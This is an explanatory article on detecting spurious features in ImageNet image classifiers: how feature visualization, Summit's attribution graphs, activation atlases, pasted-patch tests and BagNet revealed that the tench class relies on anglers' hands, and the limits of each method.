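# Finding suspected bias in image classifiers by visualizing the units that a class activates

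## Image classifiers, their internal units and the pictures made from them

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Most classifiers since the early 2010s have been neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, which are millions of internal numbers, until its scores agree with the labels on a large set of photographs. The network can therefore learn to rely on features that its builders never considered. To find such features, researchers run pictures of one class through the network, list the internal units that respond most strongly, and make pictures of what those units seem to detect. The best-known case is the tench, a yellow-brown fish. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) found that this class activates units for fingers, hands and people, among others, because anglers hold the fish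 up in its training photographs.

### ImageNet and the tench

The tench is a class in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test for image classifiers. The version in general use comes from a yearly recognition contest. It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training pictures (732 to 1,300 per class) and 50,000 validation pictures (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Each picture has exactly one label.

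The collectors found pictures by sending each class name to several search engines, along with synonyms and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture contained the object, and encouraged them to accept pictures even if the scene was cluttered. A picture of a man holding a tench on a river bank passes this check, and its label is correct. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures by hand, they found only five wrong labels.

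A correct label can leave out most of what a photograph shows. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that 15 to 21 percent of the validation pictures contain objects from more than one ImageNet class. Many of the pictures also show people, but the angler in a photograph of a tench does not add to that count, because ImageNet has no class for him. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, observe of one such photograph that the list of classes includes "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but neither "angler" nor "person".

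The contest's organizers knew that a classifier might rely on an object's surroundings. In 2011 they added a task in which a program must draw a box around the object as well as name it, to test whether it had learned the object's appearance and not just the context.

### From picture to class score

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, won the classification contest in 2014. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes it layer by layer. A single copy of the network, given one crop of each validation picture, left the right label out of its five highest-scoring labels about 10 percent of the time. Better classifiers soon appeared, but people who visualize units continued to favour InceptionV1, and Hohman and colleagues used it for the tench.

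The picture enters as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a small window of weights, the kernel, across this grid. At each stop the network multiplies the weights by the numbers under them, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The outcome is a new grid, the activation map, with high values wherever the picture matches the kernel's pattern. An edge-detecting kernel, for instance, gives a map with high values along the side of a door frame. A layer holds many kernels and so produces a stack of maps, and the next layer runs its own kernels over the whole stack. For unit $j$ of a layer:

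$$A_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i X_i * K_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $X_i$ is the $i$-th map of the layer below, $K_{ji}$ is the slice of the unit's kernel that applies to that map, the star is the sliding multiplication, and $b_j$ is a constant. A unit, which many papers call a neuron, is one channel of a layer, meaning one kernel and the map it produces. Its activation is how strongly it responds, either at one place in the picture or over the whole map.

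InceptionV1 arranges its convolutions in nine modules. Each module has four parallel branches and stacks their outputs. Three branches use windows of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5, and the fourth takes the largest value in each neighbourhood before convolving. In the first module, the branches produce 64, 128, 32 and 32 maps, for a total of 256. Researchers call the modules' outputs the "mixed" layers and treat them as the network's main stages.

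| Layer | Size of each activation map | Units |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, mixed4b, mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 in each |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

That comes to 5,488 units. Suppose a unit in mixed4d responds to hands. Its map has 14 × 14 cells, one for every 16 pixels across the picture, and a picture of an angler with both hands under a fish would produce two clusters of high values. The same kernel runs at every position, so the unit responds as strongly to a hand in the corner as to one in the middle. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes how the units' patterns change with depth, from textures and simple patterns in mixed3b, to things like eyes, leaves and water that many classes share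 in mixed4c, to patterns that match the classes fairly closely in mixed5b.

After mixed5b the network averages each of the 1,024 maps down to a single number, $\bar a_j$. The class score, or logit, is a weighted sum of these averages:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{j=1}^{1024} w_{cj}\,\bar a_j$$

The softmax then turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities by dividing each $e^{s_c}$ by the sum of these terms over all classes. The last layer is unusually easy to interpret because each score is a weighted sum, so the product $w_{cj}\,\bar a_j$ is exactly what unit $j$ adds to the score for class $c$. The effect of a unit in mixed4d can't be calculated this way, because its activation passes through several more layers first and its effect on the score depends on what else is in the picture.

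### Making a picture of what a unit detects

An activation map is a grid of bare numbers, and no unit comes with a name. Feature visualization gives it a picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, worked out the version that Hohman and colleagues used. Training holds the pictures fixed and changes the weights; feature visualization holds the weights fixed and changes the picture. It looks for

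$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_{l,j}(x)$$

where $x$ is a picture and $f_{l,j}(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$ in layer $l$, added up over its map. Nobody can solve this directly for a deep network, so the search proceeds in small steps from a picture of random noise. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. It then moves all the pixels a little way in the direction that raises the activation:

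$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f_{l,j}(x)}{\partial x}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps per picture.

Without further help this produces something like static, a mass of fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the unit strongly and mean nothing to a viewer. Olah and colleagues do not claim to understand fully why. They suspect the places where the network skips pixels or pools them, because these operations leave a checkerboard in the gradient. The remedy is regularization, which steers the search towards pictures with a more natural structure. With two common kinds written in, the objective becomes

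$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f_{l,j}(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x)$$

The term $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty suppresses static but also blurs real edges. The symbol $\tau$ is a small random change to the picture before each step, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over such changes. Olah and colleagues shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. A curve or an eye still works after these changes, but a pattern that needs every pixel in exactly the right place does not. The researchers also ran the search over the picture's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which keeps fine grain from developing faster than the larger shapes.

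A stronger kind of regularization uses a generator, a second network trained on photographs, to produce the candidate pictures. The results look the most like photographs, but the viewer can no longer tell which features came from the unit and which came from the generator. This complicates the search for bias, because a generator trained on many pictures of anglers might well add a fish next to the hand even if the unit responds only to hands.

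The same procedure can maximize a class score instead of a unit's activation. Researchers usually maximize the score rather than the probability, because the probability also rises when the other classes' scores fall. The method also works on networks that aren't convolutional. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other.

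Next to the synthetic picture, researchers usually show dataset examples, real pictures or patches that activate the unit strongly. Summit displays ten patches for each unit. The two kinds of picture have opposite weaknesses. Gradient search tends to produce one extreme synthetic picture, which may show only one of several things the unit responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in layer mixed4a whose visualization looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Further visualizations, optimized partly to differ from one another, suggested that the unit responds to fur texture instead. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and one was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

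Dataset examples are real images, but things that occur together in the world also occur together in them. If the ten top patches for a unit all show fingers around a fish, the unit may respond to the fingers, to the fish's flank, or only to the two together. An optimized picture starts from noise, so a fish should appear in it only if the fish raises the activation. This is the argument for making such pictures, although later experiments have raised doubts about how well they reflect what a unit does on ordinary photographs.

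### Core and spurious features

Once a unit has a plausible name, someone has to decide whether the named feature is part of the class. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it is likely to occur with the object without being part of it. Their example of a spurious feature is fingers for the class "band aid". *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) adds a useful test: a picture can belong to the class without the spurious feature, and the feature can appear in pictures of other classes. By these definitions, a tench's fin is core, even in a photograph that hides it, and a hand holding the fish is spurious.

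Which parts of a picture count as irrelevant depends on the list of labels as much as on the picture. Bell and Wang point out that the person who took a photograph of an angler with a tench would hardly call the angler irrelevant; he becomes so because "tench" is the only label available. They also found that researchers use "spurious" in several senses. In statistics, it describes a correlation without a causal link, but only 4 percent of the 287 machine-learning papers they examined used it that way. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data (44 percent) or was irrelevant to the task (36 percent). Some objected that it could do harm or that a human would not use it. A correlation can be spurious in one sense and not in another. Hands are not part of the definition of a tench, but they will keep predicting the label quite well as long as anglers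 supply the photographs.

### Two senses of bias

"Bias" also has two senses. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report from the US standards agency NIST, begins with the statistical sense, which is systematic distortion as opposed to random error that averages out. A classifier that uses hands as a shortcut for recognizing tench, and so gives lower scores to every tench pictured without a hand, has this kind of bias. According to the report, the statistical sense does not cover the full range of risks. Bias also means the unfair treatment of people, as when an institution's practices put a racial group at a disadvantage.

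A classifier that overlooks a fish treats nobody unfairly, but the units behind such an error can also be involved in bias that is unfair to people. Carter and colleagues noticed that the people in their visualizations of InceptionV1 had fairly uniform skin colour, and suspected that this reflected the training photographs. If so, a unit for hands might respond less to some people's hands than to others', which would matter for fairness wherever a classifier's output affected those people. Looking at units may not reveal this. Singla and Feizi warn that their method, which marks regions of a picture, could miss signals such as gender or race that are not confined to one region.

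### Four claims about a hand and a fish

Someone who finds a hand among the units for "tench" can quickly move from a modest claim to a strong one. The claims are that hands are common in the training pictures of tench, that a unit responds to hands, that the tench score depends on the hand, and that this dependence causes errors or harm.

Finding out how common hands are in the tench photographs doesn't require a network. Someone can count the photographs that show hands, checking all of them by eye (1,300 at most) because no class label covers hands. The same count is needed for other classes, such as sturgeon, because hands can help distinguish the two fish only if they appear more often with one than with the other. If the difference is large, the network could learn to use hands during training, but it may still use fins and scales and ignore the hands.

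Showing that a unit responds to hands requires measuring its activation on pictures of hands without fish, such as hands around a coffee mug, and fish without hands, such as fish in open water. A good visualization supports the interpretation. But even a clear result is weak evidence about the tench class in particular, because all 1,000 classes share the same units. The network may have learned a hand unit because of the band aid class, and tench photographs would then activate it simply because they contain hands.

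Dependence takes an intervention. On the view of causation that Bell and Wang describe, one thing causes another if changing the first also changes the second. So one removes the hand from a picture $x$ to get a second picture $x'$, and computes

$$\Delta = s_{\text{tench}}(x) - s_{\text{tench}}(x')$$

A large positive $\Delta$ across many pictures is evidence that the classifier relies on the hand. If it does, adding a hand to a picture without one should raise the score. Setting the hand unit's activation to zero, without changing the picture, tests reliance on the unit instead. A class's most active units aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to its score, because the last layer multiplies each activation by a weight before adding them up. In an invented example, a unit with an average activation of 4 and a weight of 0 for "tench" adds nothing to the score, while a unit with an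 activation of 0.5 and a weight of 2 adds 1. Removing a hand from a picture can leave a smudge that may itself lower the score, so a fair test also measures the effect of a smudge of the same size somewhere else.

A network can depend on hands and still label nearly every tench correctly. *ImageNet*'s validation pictures came from the same kinds of search as the training pictures, so they probably also show anglers holding the fish, and high accuracy on them cannot rule out a shortcut. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) concludes that spurious features can help or hurt a classifier, depending on the class. The relevant evidence is the error rate on pictures that break the usual pairing, such as a tench among water weeds or another kind of fish in an angler's hands. Errors cause harm only if somebody acts on the classifier's output and a person is worse off as a result.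 That person is hard to identify for a fish classifier, but easier for a pneumonia detector that Bell and Wang also discuss, which had picked up on a metal token that technicians place on the patient before taking a chest X-ray.

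## Observing a class: the units that the tench activates

### Arms on dumbbells and a unit for faces

Four years before Summit, researchers had already found unexpected traces of people in image classifiers. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) applied an early form of feature visualization to whole classes. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but gave no count of the photographs.

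These pictures are fairly direct evidence about the class, because a search that starts from noise should produce an arm only if arm-like patterns push the network's output towards "dumbbell". The size of the effect is unknown, so a dumbbell on a rack might score almost as well as one in a weightlifter's hand, or much worse.

In the same month, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presented a program that plots every activation map of a network while a person moves in front of a webcam. The network was nearly identical to AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and its fifth layer had 256 units with maps of 13 × 13 cells. Unit 151 in that layer responded to human faces, even when the pose, distance or lighting changed, and to the faces of a cat and some lions. ImageNet has no class for faces, but Yosinski and colleagues attribute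 the unit to the many training photographs that contain them, because a face is useful partial information for later deciding the class. They also found units that responded to text and shoulders.

A network can therefore learn a unit for hands without having a class for hands. The webcam also showed that dataset examples can miss some of what a unit responds to. Unit 2 in the same layer responded most strongly to dog faces, and none of the nine training pictures that activated it most contained flowers, but the live plot showed it responding to flowers on a blanket.

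### How Summit counts units

*Inceptionism* examined one class at a time, and the webcam program examined one picture at a time. In 2019, Hohman and colleagues built Summit to summarize how a network responds to all the pictures in each of the 1,000 classes. They ran it on InceptionV1 with ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures.

For each picture and each unit, Summit first reduces the activation map to its largest value:

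$$z_{ij} = \max_p A_j(x_i, p)$$

Here $x_i$ is the picture, $j$ the unit and $p$ a position in the unit's map. Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum to measure how strongly a feature is present anywhere in the picture. Averaging over the map would dilute a feature that occupies only a small part of it.

The second step turns these values into shares. Within one layer, Summit divides each unit's maximum by the sum of the maxima of all the units:

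$$\hat z_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{ik}}$$

Summit then sorts the units by share and records them from the top down, for as long as the running total stays within 3 percent. Hohman and colleagues also considered recording a fixed number of units per picture, but saw two problems with this simpler rule. If a single unit dominates a picture, the rule adds others that hardly respond, and if many units respond about equally, it cuts off most of them arbitrarily. They also found that the maxima often followed a power law, with a few very large values and a long tail of small ones, which suits a threshold on the total.

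Three percent is a strict limit because the strongest units each hold at least an average share of the total. The units that together hold 3 percent of the total can therefore be at most 3 percent of a layer's units. This is at most 7 of the 256 units in mixed3a, 15 of the 528 in mixed4d and 30 of the 1,024 in mixed5b, and usually fewer.

Finally, Summit counts the pictures of class $c$ for which unit $j$ is on the list, and stores the count as the entry $N_{cj}$. These counts are the class-level summary. Because each class has a row of counts for every layer, Summit can also compare classes, and it ranks the others by how closely their rows resemble the selected class's row.

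### A worked example

This invented example has a layer with four units, for hands, scales, fins and water, and a class with three pictures. With so few units, a threshold of 3 percent would record nothing, so the example uses 80 percent. The activations in each picture add up to 10.

| | Hand | Scales | Fin | Water | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | hand, scales |
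| Picture 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | scales, water |
| Picture 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | hand, scales |
| Count | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | |

In the first picture, the hand unit has a share of 50 percent and the scales unit 30 percent, which exactly fills the quota of 80 percent. In the second, the scales and water units reach 70 percent together. Adding the fin unit would bring the total to 90 percent, so Summit leaves it out. The fin unit has a final count of zero even though it responds to all three pictures.

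The counts also depend on the threshold. At 60 percent, only the strongest unit in each picture would qualify, and the counts would be 2, 1, 0 and 0, putting the hand ahead of the scales. Hohman and colleagues report that such choices made little difference in their tests once there were many pictures. Even with many pictures, a count ignores how far a unit exceeded the threshold, so the hand unit's 6 in the third picture counts the same as the scales unit's 2.

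None of this involves the class score. Two networks could compute that score directly as a weighted sum of the same four activations and differ only in their weights. If network A has weights of 0 for the hand, 1 for scales, 2 for the fin and 0 for water, its scores for the three pictures are 5, 8 and 4. If network B has weights of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, in the same order, its scores are 6.5, 3 and 7. Setting the hand unit to zero leaves network A's scores unchanged but lowers network B's to 1.5, 2 and 1.

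Summit would give both networks the same counts because their activations are the same. In network A, the fin unit has a count of zero but supplies about half of the total score. In a third network, the hand unit could have a negative weight, so a hand in the picture would lower the score for "tench".

The maximum adds another complication in the real network, because the final layer uses each map's average. Say a unit in mixed5b has a value of 8 in one of its 49 cells and zero in the others, while another unit has 2 in every cell. The first has the larger maximum, but its average is only 0.16, so with equal weights it would contribute less than a tenth as much to the score as the second.

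### From counts to a graph

A list of active units doesn't explain how a later unit comes to respond. Summit therefore also estimates how strongly each unit influences the units of the next layer. The influence of lower unit $i$ on upper unit $j$ is the term $X_i * K_{ji}$ in the sum that produces the upper unit's map. This term is itself a map, and Summit again keeps the maximum:

$$L_{ij} = \max_p\, (X_i * K_{ji})(p)$$

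For each upper unit in each picture, Summit records the five lower units that influence it most, then counts how often each pair occurs across the class. Hohman and colleagues used a fixed number here because the influence values followed a power law less often than the activations did. When an inception module has two convolutions in a row between one mixed layer and the next, Summit merges the path into a single connection and gives it the smaller of the two values.

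Because Summit takes the maximum, its connections favour units that add to another unit's response and tend to miss those that suppress it. Suppose a finger unit contributes 8 to an upper unit at one position and 0 at another, and a water unit contributes 0 and −15. The two maxima are 8 and 0, so the finger unit ranks higher although the water unit has the larger effect.

The counts and connections together form a large graph, with a few thousand vertices (the units) and a few hundred thousand edges. To shrink it to a readable size, Hohman and colleagues used Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. Imagine a walker who moves from unit to unit, choosing heavier edges more often, and who now and then jumps to a unit picked according to a set of starting weights. A unit's rank is the share of time the walker spends there. In the standard form,

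$$r_j = (1-d)\,p_j + d \sum_i r_i\, \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from $i$ to $j$, $d$ is the chance of following an edge instead of jumping, and $p_j$ is the starting weight. Summit bases the starting weights on the activation counts, divided by the largest count in the layer so that every layer has the same scale. It runs the algorithm for 100 rounds, which takes about 30 seconds per class. Then, in each layer, it keeps the highest-ranked units until they hold 7.5 percent of that layer's total rank.

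The result is the class's attribution graph. A unit can appear in it because it has a high count, strong connections with other units, or both. The graph runs from mixed3a at the bottom to mixed5b at the top. A feature visualization represents each unit and is larger if the unit's count is higher. Thicker lines mark more frequent connections. Pointing at a unit shows its ten dataset examples, and moving the pointer across it shows four more synthetic images, optimized to differ from one another.

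The graph stops at mixed5b, so it doesn't use the 1,024 weights that turn that layer's activations into a score for "tench". The class determines only which photographs are used. Summit could also produce a graph for a thousand wedding pictures, even though ImageNet has no class for weddings.

### The tench and the lionfish

InceptionV1 classifies tench accurately, so its error rate gave no reason to suspect bias. When Hohman and colleagues followed the tench graph upwards from mixed3a, they found many units that they interpreted as detectors of fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water. Units for fish and scales first appeared only in mixed4d, the sixth of the nine main layers. These units covered only the fish's body, and the graph contained none for its eye, face or fins.

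One of the units seemed to detect hands holding a fish, and its strongest connections from earlier layers came from units for scales, people and fish. The dataset examples included many patches with fingers around a fish. The researchers then looked at the tench photographs and found that most show a person holding the fish. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), a paper on altered pictures, confirms this and describes a large fraction of the training pictures as anglers presenting their catch to the camera. Neither work gives an exact number.

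Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network represents the tench by combining people detectors with detectors for a brown fish body and scales. In a caption, they go further and describe the tench prediction as "dependent on" the unit for hands holding fish. The photographs and dataset examples support the first claim reasonably well, if "represents" means that tench pictures activate such units. The claim of dependence is about the score, which the graph doesn't contain.

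The absence of fins from the list is also weak evidence. A unit can respond to every picture of a class and still not make the list, as the fin unit in the worked example does. A tench's fins are small, dark and often partly hidden by a hand, so a fin unit could easily miss the top 3 percent and still contribute to the score through a large weight.

To see whether people units appear for fish in general, Hohman and colleagues looked at the lionfish, which people don't pick up because it has venomous spines. Its graph contained no people units and few units for parts of a fish, but many for textures such as stripes and quills. In the final layers, these fed a strongly active unit for an orange fish in water.

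The comparison rules out the explanation that InceptionV1 activates its people units for anything with scales. It also fits the researchers' account of where the tench units come from. In their slides for a 2019 conference, Hohman and colleagues showed the tench graph under the title "Unexpected Features" and followed it with the reminder "Data is important too!" But the comparison with lionfish doesn't show whether the network uses the hands. Even if it ignored hands when scoring tench, the hand units would still respond to photographs of anglers and not to photographs of a reef, so both graphs would be unchanged.

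### Five units that had to go

Hohman and colleagues also found five units, two in mixed3a and three in mixed3b, that seemed important to almost every class and had no sensible meaning. Unit 67 in mixed3a, for example, responds to the frame of the picture. The researchers checked that these units responded whatever the picture showed, first by hand in more than 100 classes and then by computer in all 1,000. They removed the five units and regenerated every graph, because high activations had wrongly marked these units as important to many classes.

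This repair implies that a unit can be among the most active for a class and still give no information about that class. The five units were easy to spot because they had no recognizable meaning. A unit for skin-coloured surfaces or blurred backgrounds might also respond to hundreds of classes, but it would stay in the graph because its visualization would make sense to a viewer.

### Activation atlases

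Summit treats every unit separately. In the same year, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* examined combinations of units. Carter and his co-authors compare units to letters, since knowing the alphabet reveals less about what a language can express than seeing how letters form words.

They fed one million ImageNet training pictures through InceptionV1 and picked one random position in each, away from the edges. The activations of all of a layer's units at that position form a list of numbers, or vector, with 512 entries in a layer such as mixed4c. UMAP, an algorithm that arranges long vectors on a flat surface so that similar ones lie close together, turned the million vectors into a map. The researchers laid a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average $v$ they then optimized a picture whose own activation vector $h$ points in the same direction,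 by maximizing

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}}$$

This is the usual product $h \cdot v$ multiplied by the $n$-th power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a larger $n$ puts more emphasis on direction than on strength.

Unlike Summit, the atlas includes an estimate of what the activations do to the class scores. For each vector and each class, the researchers calculated

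$$h \cdot \nabla_h s_c$$

The gradient $\nabla_h s_c$ measures how fast the score for class $c$ rises with each activation. Multiplying it by the activations roughly estimates their total contribution, which the atlas averages over each cell. For layers before mixed5b, the estimate treats everything after the layer as linear. In the earliest layers, the estimates are small and the top classes are fairly arbitrary.

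The atlas for mixed4c has a region full of people. According to the estimates, the activations there support classes of things that people use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie", and activities like basketball. Another region shows lakes, beaches and open sea. Its activations support "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", although no animal is visible in the pictures. In both regions, the surroundings appear to add to the score for an object, as is suspected for the tench.

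Carter and colleagues also made atlases for pairs of similar classes, sorting the activations by how much more they supported one class than the other. In the atlas for "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The researchers concluded that the network used its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. In the atlas for "grey whale" and "great white shark", the shark side showed a pattern that also supported "baseball". It appeared to respond to both a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. In the atlas for "frying pan" and "wok", the wok side showed noodles.

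### Pasting in a baseball

The researchers tested predictions based on these readings. If a baseball's stitching counts towards "great white shark", pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale should change the label. A small baseball made "great white shark" the top class, and a larger one changed the label to "baseball". Noodles pasted into a photograph of a frying pan had a weaker effect, consistent with their position nearer the middle of the atlas.

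After these single cases, Carter and colleagues tested ten patches on 1,000 training pictures of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 2 of 5 pictures. When they chose the best of the four corners and the best size for each picture, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. For comparison, they pasted in patches of random noise, since any patch can cover part of the original object.

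The patch tests go further than Summit because they change a picture and measure the result. They also show that features can support a class for different reasons. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs show noodles in woks more often than in frying pans, which would make noodles a spurious feature like the angler's hand. Sharks don't appear alongside baseballs in photographs, but this network responds to a baseball's stitching as if it were teeth. Removing unusual photographs from the training set might help with the noodles but would not help with the baseball.

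Carter and colleagues acknowledge that their result is limited. They tested one network, not every pair of classes yielded a working patch, and computer-optimized patches mislead classifiers far more reliably. People who had studied the atlas also chose the patches, so the success rate of 2 in 5 applies to their best guesses rather than to a typical feature on the map.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell later automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022). They used a generator to produce synthetic patches that push one class towards another, then searched 265,457 pictures for those that activate the network's second-to-last layer most like the synthetic patches do. This method reproduced all nine earlier ImageNet examples that they knew of, three of them from the atlas. In most cases it found features similar to those that people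 had found by hand, which is good evidence that the original patches weren't flukes.

Casper and colleagues next tried each of the 1,000 classes against the five classes that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 patches this produced, 6.9 percent changed the label to the intended class at least half the time. Pieces of the actual object, cut from the middle of pictures of the intended class, did somewhat better than these misleading features, at 10.4 percent. The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. Of 1,000 patches meant to change the label from clothing to a vehicle, street sign or traffic light, only one worked on at least half of the pictures.

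Some of the patches that Casper and colleagues found suggest an association like the suspected one between hands and tench. Pasting a picture of a young child next to a bicycle built for two made the network label the bicycle a tricycle, which they attribute to bias in the dataset. Photographs of tricycles often include children, just as photographs of tench often include the hands of the anglers holding them.

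### What the tench graph leaves open

The researchers named the units in Summit's graphs by interpreting the visualizations and patches themselves. Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that Summit can't automatically measure whether a unit has a clear meaning. The atlases suggest that early layers respond to textures and simple patterns, so it is surprising that Hohman and colleagues report finger, hand and people units starting in the early layers of the tench graph. A unit in mixed3a might well respond to rounded, skin-coloured edges, which many things besides fingers have. It would be easy to name such a unit after fingers if they appeared in all ten of its patches. The patches may also not show a unit's second meaning, like the flowers that activated the dog-face unit in 2015.

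Even a correctly named unit may have little to do with the tench in particular. People units also appear in Summit's graph for "horsecart", next to units for spoked wheels and horses' hips. Apart from excluding five units, Summit's published graphs make no allowance for how often a unit makes the list in other classes. Suppose that a hand unit is on the list for 60 percent of tench pictures and 50 percent of all pictures, while a fin unit is on the list for 10 percent of tench pictures and 1 percent of all pictures. Summit would draw the hand unit six times as large as the fin unit, even though the fin unit is ten times as frequent for tench as for pictures in general and the hand unit only 1.2 times. Summit's counts for all classes would be enough to calculate the real figures, and the code that Hohman, Park and colleagues released includes an analysis of which units all the classes use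 most in each layer.

A correction of this kind would show which units are characteristic of tench photographs, but not which of them the network uses to score a tench. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found that a picture can strongly activate a unit that is of little use to the prediction. They therefore rank pictures by relevance, which they calculate backwards from the class score. Each unit passes its relevance down to the units below it in proportion to what they contributed to its activation, so a unit with no path to the tench score receives none, however active it is. Achtibat and colleagues rate Summit's explanations as only partly specific to a class and point out that Summit can't explain the label of any individual picture.

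Hohman and colleagues anticipated the first of these criticisms. They note that researchers haven't agreed on the best way to calculate what a unit contributes, and they suggest that Summit could count relevance scores instead of activations. That would connect the graph to the class score by calculation, but they didn't test the connection by removing a hand from a photograph or switching off a hand unit to see whether the score for "tench" fell. Experiments that altered tench photographs came later.

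## Other inspection methods applied to the tench

Summit's evidence comes from one network and from counts of active units, which have no connection to the class score. Other researchers have examined the tench in different networks, using methods that start from the score or measure an effect on it, and they also found fingers, hands or faces.

### Fingers in BagNet's strongest patches

In an ordinary convolutional network, each further layer of 3 × 3 windows widens the area of the picture that a unit responds to, until a single unit responds to most of it. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a network in which no unit responds to more than a small square patch. They started with ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, and replaced most of its 3 × 3 windows with 1 × 1 windows. They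 trained versions with patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels a side, the largest of which covers about 2 percent of the picture.

BagNet scores every patch separately for every class and then takes the average:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big(w_c\cdot h(x_p)+b_c\big)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of the $P$ overlapping patches, $h(x_p)$ is the list of 2,048 activations the network computes from it, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and the constant for class $c$. InceptionV1 also ends with an average and a weighted sum, but each cell of its last layer depends on much of the picture. In BagNet, each patch's contribution is exact and doesn't depend on the patch's position or the rest of the picture. As Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five loose wheels would give BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

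The version with 33-pixel patches had the right label among its top five for 87.6 percent of pictures. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5 percent, about the same as AlexNet's, so small details are evidently enough to recognize most ImageNet pictures.

To see which details BagNet relied on, Brendel and Bethge ran the validation pictures through it and picked out the patches with the highest score for each class. For "tench", these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. Like Hohman and colleagues, Brendel and Bethge traced this to photographs of people holding up the fish. BagNet used similar shortcuts for other classes. It recognized grooms mainly by the place where the suit meets the neck, and book jackets by the text on them, so it also took text on T-shirts as evidence for a book jacket.

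This is more direct evidence than Summit's, because a high patch score is by definition a contribution to the tench score. But BagNet can't show which part of a patch produced its score. In a patch with fingers and a green background, the green may count for as much as the fingers. The strongest patches may also supply only a small part of the total. Suppose a picture has 500 patches. Ten patches of fingers score 40 each, 200 patches of the fish's flank score 6 each, and the rest score 0. The finger patches would rank highest, but after averaging over all 500 patches, they would add only 0.8 to the class score, while the flank would add 2.4.

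### How closely other networks resemble BagNet

BagNet has a special design, so findings about it apply to other classifiers only if they work in a similar way. Brendel and Bethge compared it with VGG-16, a simpler network from 2014, and with several deeper networks. The class scores of VGG-16 and the 33-pixel BagNet had a correlation of 0.88. The researchers treat this as only a first hint, since two networks can produce similar scores in different ways.

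A second comparison tested whether distant parts of a picture affect each other's contribution. Let $\delta_i$ be changes to separate parts of picture $x$. If the parts contribute independently, then

$$s(x)-s\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big(s(x)-s(x+\delta_i)\big)$$

so that changing all the parts at once has the same effect as adding up the separate changes. In BagNet this holds exactly if the changes are further apart than the width of a patch. Brendel and Bethge blanked out a grid of squares covering about a quarter of the picture, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. In deeper and more accurate networks they interacted more.

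The third comparison used BagNet's patch scores to choose which parts of a picture to hide from another network. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 highest-scoring 8 × 8 pixel squares, about 13 percent of the picture, and recorded the average probability that remained for the leading class. They did the same with four established methods that calculate importance inside the tested network, of which DeepLIFT did best.

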